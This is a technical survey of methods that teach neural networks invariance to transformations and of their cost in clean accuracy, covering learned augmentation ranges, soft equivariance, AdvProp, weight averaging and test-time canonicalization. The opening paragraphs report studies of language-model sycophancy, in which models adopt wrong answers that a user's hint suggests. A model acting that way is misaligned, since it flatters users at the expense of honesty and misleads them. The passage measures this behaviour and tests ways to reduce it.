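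A model's own answers can be poor targets too. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) found that consistency training can make already sycophantic models more sycophantic. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, only 45% of Gemma's own answers were correct. They tried a version of output training that kept only correct targets and supplied the right answer when the hint named it. Correct hints still lost slightly more influence than wrong ones, so wrong targets do not explain why models stop using correct hints.

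The fine-tuning procedure can also cause a large loss. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, compared two ways of training on the same pairs of clean and hinted prompts. The first was output training on answers collected in advance. In the second, the model in training writes a new answer to the hinted prompt at every step, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees the clean prompt, scores each token. The loss at token t is

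log p(y_t | x′) − log p₀(y_t | x)

where p is the model in training, p₀ is the frozen copy, and both also see the tokens written so far.

Training on answers collected in advance lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by 15 to 35 points on three tests covering science, mathematics and following instructions. Training on new answers collected during training kept accuracy within about seven points of the original. It also reduced sycophancy more. Averaged over three models, the share of hinted wrong answers they adopted fell from 15.4% to 8.1%, compared with 11.2% when the answers were collected in advance. Both methods taught gpt-oss-20b to ignore the same hints, so most of its loss in accuracy came from how it was trained.

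These results suggest that lost information mainly hurts a model when the user's text is useful, while poor targets and fine-tuning cause most of the large losses on ordinary tests. To measure each effect in one model, an experiment would need the following comparisons, with the same number of updates and several runs of each:

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning itself | The original model against one trained on its own answers to clean prompts |
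| Lost information | Clean against hinted training prompts with the same target answers, tested without hints, with right hints and with wrong hints |
| Poor targets | The model's own answers against an older model's answers and verified correct ones, with the same prompts |

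## What reduces the cost in clean accuracy?

The best remedy depends on the cause. If clean accuracy drops because the network trains badly on altered inputs, a better training procedure can prevent the drop. In one study, it turned a three-point drop into a small gain. If accuracy drops because the network ignores a useful cue, the only ways to avoid this are to impose less invariance or to impose it only on the inputs that need it. The easiest change to try first is a penalty weight that is smaller or rises gradually during training.

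### Learning how far to transform

Augmentation needs a range, such as rotations of up to 30 degrees, and people usually choose it by hand. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, introduced *Augerino*, which learns the range while the network trains. For rotations, it draws a number ε evenly between −1 and 1 and turns the picture by θε, so every angle from −θ to θ is equally likely. The loss is

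average of ℓ(f(x turned by θε), y) − λθ²

The angle is θ times a random number, so the loss changes smoothly with θ and gradient descent can adjust θ along with the weights. At test time, the network averages its predictions over several random angles.

One of their experiments shows why both terms are necessary. Pictures of two video-game characters are either within 45 degrees of upright or within 45 degrees of upside down, and the label gives both the character and which way up it is. Suppose θ is 60 degrees. Augmentation can then turn an upright picture as far as 105 degrees and bring an upside-down one back to 75. Between 75 and 105 degrees, identical images carry different labels, so no network can get them all right. If both positions are equally common and the tilts are evenly spread, the lowest possible classification loss is

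0, for θ up to 45°

(θ − 45)² / (90θ), for θ from 45° to 90°

At 60 degrees the loss is 0.042, and gradient descent lowers it by narrowing the range until the overlap disappears. Below 45 degrees the loss is zero at every θ, so it doesn't favour 40 degrees over 5. Adding the term −λθ² rewards wider ranges, and a weak reward is enough. With angles in radians, the two terms balance at about 48 degrees when λ = 0.05 and at about 46 degrees when λ = 0.01.

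Benton and colleagues learned a range close to 45 degrees with each of three values of λ, and from starting ranges that were too wide or too narrow. When the label was the angle itself, the range shrank to almost nothing. *AugNet*, a related method from *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022), also finds the 45-degree range, but not when it uses Augerino's reward term, which suggests that the form of the reward can matter more than its size.

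On ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, a 13-layer convolutional network scored 90.6% without augmentation, 92.6% with standard crops and flips, and 93.8% with Augerino using four transformed copies of each picture in training. With one copy, Augerino scored 92.2%, slightly less than standard crops and flips, so the extra copies may explain the gain. These results do not include shifted accuracy.

Augerino narrows the range only when a transformation raises the training loss. This protects against turning a 6 into a 9, but not against losing a cue such as the upright pose of chairs. A flexible network can fit the training chairs at every angle, so the loss would stay flat and Augerino's reward for wider ranges would extend the range to a full turn. In the two-cue example, flipping the nuisance cue raises the training loss, so Augerino would keep the cue and accuracy would still be poor after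 the shift.

Augerino learns one range of transformations for all classes. *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021) proposes a separate range for each class, since a transformation that suits one class may not suit another. Setting these ranges may be complicated, because in the cropping results the class that loses accuracy is often not the one whose images need milder cropping.

### Relaxing a built-in symmetry

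An architecture can also favour a symmetry without enforcing it. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, write each layer's weights as a sum A + B, where A is equivariant and B is unrestricted, and add to the loss

‖A‖² / (2σ_a²) + ‖B‖² / (2σ_b²)

with σ_a much larger than σ_b, so that weights in B are more expensive. In their simulations of moving objects, σ_a² was 100,000 and σ_b² was 1.

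Suppose a layer takes a weighted sum of two inputs, and swapping them should make no difference, which requires equal weights. If the best weights are 1.0 and 0.8, A can supply 0.9 for both, and B can supply the remaining 0.1 and −0.1. The penalty on B is then only 0.01, compared with 0.82 if B supplied everything. The layer stays nearly symmetric but can still fit the small departure from symmetry.

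In the simulations, this method matched an equivariant network when the symmetry was exact and an ordinary network when the symmetry was wrong. It beat both when the symmetry was approximate, as for a pendulum in the wind. Finzi and colleagues also used the method on CIFAR-10 to relax the shift symmetry that ordinary convolution enforces strictly. The relaxed network scored 87.4%, the convolutional network 88.0%, and a network with no built-in symmetry 62.4%. Relaxing a symmetry that suits the data therefore lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points.

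The method did not always help. In predicting the movements of simulated robots, it reduced the error after 100 steps from 3.9% to 2.8% for a swimming robot but raised it from 16% to 20% for a four-legged one. Wang, who uses a version that penalises the output of the unrestricted part, calls it "a tunable dial, not a free lunch". With a strong penalty the network becomes strictly symmetric, with a weak one it behaves like an ordinary network, and in between its symmetry is not guaranteed to be exact.

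*Partial equivariance* relaxes the symmetry in only some layers. Finzi and colleagues report that earlier researchers got their best results on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a similar set of larger photographs, by making the later layers equivariant to fewer and fewer rotations and reflections. This suits photographs, where small details occur at more angles than whole objects do.

### Separate statistics for clean and altered images

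Batch normalisation can work badly when a batch mixes clean and altered pictures, because it rescales both with the same statistics. If a feature averages 1 on clean pictures and 3 on altered ones, an evenly mixed batch has a mean of 2, which suits neither. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which keeps a main set of statistics for clean pictures and an auxiliary set for altered ones. Both kinds of picture train the same convolutional weights, and the network uses only the main set at test time.

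The altered pictures had small worst-case pixel changes. On clean ImageNet photographs, the results were:

| Network | Ordinary training | Both kinds, shared statistics | Both kinds, separate statistics (AdvProp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

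In the ResNets, separate statistics turned every loss in clean accuracy into a gain. The two methods differ only in how they normalise, so this is strong evidence that the training method caused the loss. EfficientNet-B7, a larger and more accurate convolutional network, gained accuracy even with shared statistics. Its mean corruption error still improved more with separate statistics, falling from 59.4 to 52.9, than with shared ones, which lowered it to 56.0.

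In another test, Xie and colleagues measured the mismatch directly by classifying clean photographs with the auxiliary statistics. Accuracy fell from 77.1% to 73.7% in the smallest EfficientNet and from 85.2% to 83.3% in B7, although the weights were the same. Larger networks seem to process the two kinds of picture more similarly.

Separate batch-normalisation statistics matter less for milder alterations. Adding a third set for images that AutoAugment had rotated, sheared or recoloured raised clean accuracy by at most 0.3 points, and the two largest networks did not improve at all. In the *AugMax* experiments, separate statistics for AugMix images also barely changed accuracy on corrupted images.

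In the experiments in the table, AdvProp needs about seven forward and backward passes per picture instead of one, because it takes five gradient steps to make the altered picture and then trains the network on both versions. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) aims to cut that extra computation. Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp only on convolutional networks, and it doesn't apply directly to a vision transformer without batch normalisation.

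Two simpler ways of giving clean pictures more influence work less reliably. One is to train on altered pictures alone and then finish on clean ones. When Xie and colleagues did this, EfficientNet-B3 scored 81.5%, up from 78.2% without the clean finish but still just below the 81.7% of ordinary training. EfficientNet-B7 ended 0.3 points above ordinary training. The other way is to draw clean pictures more often throughout training. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), doubling their sampling weight on CIFAR-10 raised clean accuracy from 92.1% to 92.8% for a ResNet-18 and from 94.2% to 94.6% for a WideResNet. Accuracy under the largest pixel changes rose by 1.4 points for the ResNet-18 but fell by 1.6 points for the WideResNet.

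### Combining an ordinary and a robust network

One can also train an ordinary network and a robust one separately, then combine them. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) mixes their output probabilities, which works with any two classifiers but requires running both for every prediction.

Averaging the weights gives a single network instead:

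weights = (1 − α) × ordinary weights + α × robust weights

Averaging the weights of two networks usually fails if they were trained from different random starts. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, so averaging them unit by unit mixes unrelated features. Averaging works much better when one network is a fine-tuned copy of the other. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, took CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, and averaged its weights from before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. This improved accuracy on five shifted test sets by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. Those test sets contain natural shifts such as sketches and new photographs, so the result may not carry over to a network trained to ignore one particular transformation.

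### Averaging over the orbit at test time

Orbit averaging at test time can give an augmented network the same guarantee as a built-in symmetry. Adly compared the two on points in a plane, with labels that stay the same when a point makes 1/n of a full turn about the centre. The invariant model passes all n rotated copies of a point through a small network and averages the outputs, in training and at test time. The augmented model does the same in training but sees only one copy at test time, unless averaging is added. The table shows how many training examples each needed to reach 80% accuracy:

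| n | Invariant model | Augmented, one copy at test time | Augmented, averaged at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 50 | 3,200 | 50 |
| 4 | 50 | not reached | 50 |
| 8 | 800 | not reached | 800 |
| 12 | 1,600 | not reached | 1,600 |

The first and last columns match because the two models are the same computation. They share the network, starting weights, optimiser and loss, and their validation accuracy was identical at every epoch.

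The failures in the middle column are weak evidence about ordinary augmentation, because Adly's training loss uses the average output over the copies, while ordinary augmentation computes a separate loss for each copy. If positive is correct and the outputs on two copies are +3 and −1, the average (+1) is right even though the second output is wrong. Botev and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they averaged the logits in training and tested on single images.

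The match doesn't extend to networks with equivariant layers, such as those of Cohen and Welling. Each of these layers combines responses from several orientations, whereas averaging at test time keeps the transformed copies separate until the final output. Both methods give an exactly invariant answer for a finite group, but they compute different functions and may differ in accuracy.

Adly mainly wanted to measure how much data a symmetry saves. In theory, an invariant model needs about n times fewer examples. The *exchange rate* is the slope of log₂(examples for the ordinary network ÷ examples for the invariant one) against log₂ n, so the predicted slope is 1. Adly measured 1.28, but the interval that allows for variation between training runs is −0.63 to 1.72. A repeat with more finely spaced training sizes gave −0.82, with an even wider interval. In the main experiment, the invariant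 network needed one-sixteenth as many examples at n = 12, but these results do not establish a precise rate, and they come from networks with 1,185 weights.

### Canonicalization with pretrained models

Recent canonicalization methods use large pretrained models to measure how normal a picture looks. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, make several versions of a picture, such as eight rotations, and score each with CLIP and with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The CLIP score favours pictures that clearly match some category, and the Stable Diffusion score favours pictures from which the generator can accurately remove added noise. Only the version with the best combined score goes to the classifier, which needs no retraining.

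On ImageNet, with random rotations by multiples of 45 degrees, this raised accuracy on rotated pictures but lowered it on upright ones:

| Classifier | Upright, before → after | Rotated, before → after | Rotated, with the true angle known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% → 64.4% | 49.0% → 62.4% | 70.8% |
| Vision transformer | 79.4% → 72.7% | 58.8% → 71.2% | 77.4% |
| CLIP | 77.1% → 75.2% | 67.0% → 73.9% | 75.3% |

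The loss on upright pictures comes from choosing the wrong angle, and would be zero if the true angle were known. CLIP loses least, probably because it classifies pictures that end up tilted more accurately. Based on these figures, canonicalization raises overall accuracy for ResNet-50 once about 40% of pictures come from the rotated source, and for CLIP once about 22% do.

A natural remedy is to leave upright pictures unchanged. In a preliminary test, Singhal and colleagues could tell upright from rotated pictures with 95% accuracy by comparing a picture's score with the scores of its two quarter-turned copies. If the result holds up, this remedy would avoid most of the loss in clean accuracy and much of the computation.

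Choosing one good rotation of the image (canonicalization) worked better than averaging over all of them. With CLIP on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 65.4% without any correction, 82.8% with averaging and 93.7% with canonicalization. Averaging weights awkward angles as heavily as the upright one. On the larger STL-10 photographs, the difference was only 0.9 points. Canonicalization also takes about 56 times the computation of a single prediction, compared with 8 times for averaging.

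When several versions of an input are good, using them together can give higher accuracy than using only the best one. Singhal and colleagues generated views of three-dimensional objects from other directions. Accuracy averaged over all starting viewpoints was 79.5% with the single best-scoring view, 84.5% with the ten best and 76.4% with ten random ones. This method does not strictly guarantee invariance, because a generator has to invent the hidden side of the object.

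### More data, larger models and pretraining

More labelled data reduces the loss of clean accuracy from training against pixel changes, and robust self-training gets part of the same benefit from unlabelled data. Using a larger model also helps. AdvProp raised clean accuracy by at most 0.4 points in EfficientNets smaller than B4 and by at least 0.6 points in those larger than B4. The smallest network did best with the weakest pixel changes and B7 with the strongest, which fits the idea that small networks lack the capacity to learn from heavily altered pictures.

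Built-in symmetry can still help at scale. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained equivariant and ordinary transformers of many sizes to predict how rigid objects interact. The equivariant transformers learned from fewer examples, though augmentation closed that gap after enough epochs. But they also predicted better at every computing budget tested. The task was a simulation with an exact symmetry, so enforcing that symmetry discarded no useful information about pose.

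Some symmetries are also easier to learn than others. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a two-block transformer on point clouds with a limited number of transformed copies of each. On ModelNet10, a ten-class dataset related to ModelNet40, the model learned to ignore shifts and changes of scale from few copies, needed more for rotations, and had more trouble with combinations of these. On a synthetic dataset, transformations that distort angles, such as shearing, were the hardest. Invariance learned from small rotations, shifts and scalings also held for larger ones.

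The attention mechanism helps explain why rotation is learnable. Attention compares points i and j with a score xᵢᵀBxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score is an inner product, which rotation leaves unchanged. Rotation can also shift the scores by the same amount without affecting the attention weights, because the weights depend only on differences between scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same weights as 5 and 4, about 0.73 and 0.27. In a transformer trained with 16 rotated copies of each shape, the attention weights hardly changed when a new shape was rotated. Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested accuracy on transformed shapes, so their results do not show how much this invariance reduces accuracy on the originals.

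Pretraining is probably the most practical source of extra data. Without canonicalization, rotation lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 10 points and ResNet-50's by 24, though the two also differ in architecture and size. A pretrained network can also help train a robust one. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, 2026) starts with two copies of a pretrained vision transformer. One stays fixed and receives clean pictures, while the other receives distorted versions and is trained to reproduce the first copy's features and attention. The second copy is then fine-tuned on labelled distorted pictures.

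On ImageNet-100, this raised accuracy under heavy blur from 80.1% to 83.9% and under heavy noise from 82.6% to 84.6%, compared with fine-tuning alone. Some of the gain may come from the 25 additional epochs of training. Alexis and colleagues tested one transformer, trained a separate copy for each distortion and did not report clean accuracy. A user who can first detect which pictures are distorted could keep the original network for the clean ones and lose no accuracy on them.

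### Robustness that fades during training

The early layers of a network may become less robust as training goes on. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, found that the first layers of a ResNet-18 respond most similarly to clean and corrupted pictures early in training, and that the similarity then declines. They tried two remedies. One freezes the early layers after a few epochs, and the other resets them to their earlier weights partway through training and then changes them only slowly. The table gives the results as "frozen / reset", with the mean corruption error averaged over four benchmarks:

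| Network or recipe | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | ImageNet | 76.1% → 76.2% / 74.1% | 73.4 → 72.9 / 72.4 |
| ResNet-50 with AutoAugment | ImageNet | 76.4% → 74.3% / 74.3% | 74.9 → 74.1 / 73.0 |
| WideResNet-50 | ImageNet-100 | 85.6% → 84.9% / 85.3% | 88.0 → 77.2 / 76.5 |
| EfficientFormer-L1 (a small transformer) | ImageNet-100 | 91.6% → 92.5% / 92.0% | 71.4 → 66.7 / 70.1 |

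On the full ImageNet, resetting and freezing mostly trade clean accuracy for robustness. Resetting lowered clean accuracy by about two points or more in all five training recipes, and freezing did so in four. EfficientFormer improved in both clean accuracy and robustness, but on the smaller dataset.

The explanation is also open to doubt. When Yang, Shi and colleagues varied the epoch at which they froze the early layers of a ResNet-18, robustness was slightly better the earlier they froze them, even at epoch 0, before the layers had learned anything. The benefit may therefore come from preventing these layers from adapting too closely to clean images, not from preserving robust features learned early. There is no sign of similar fading for small rotations, shifts and changes of scale. *SEIS* reports that the invariance and equivariance scores of a ResNet-18's layers settled within about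 ten epochs and changed little over the remaining 190.
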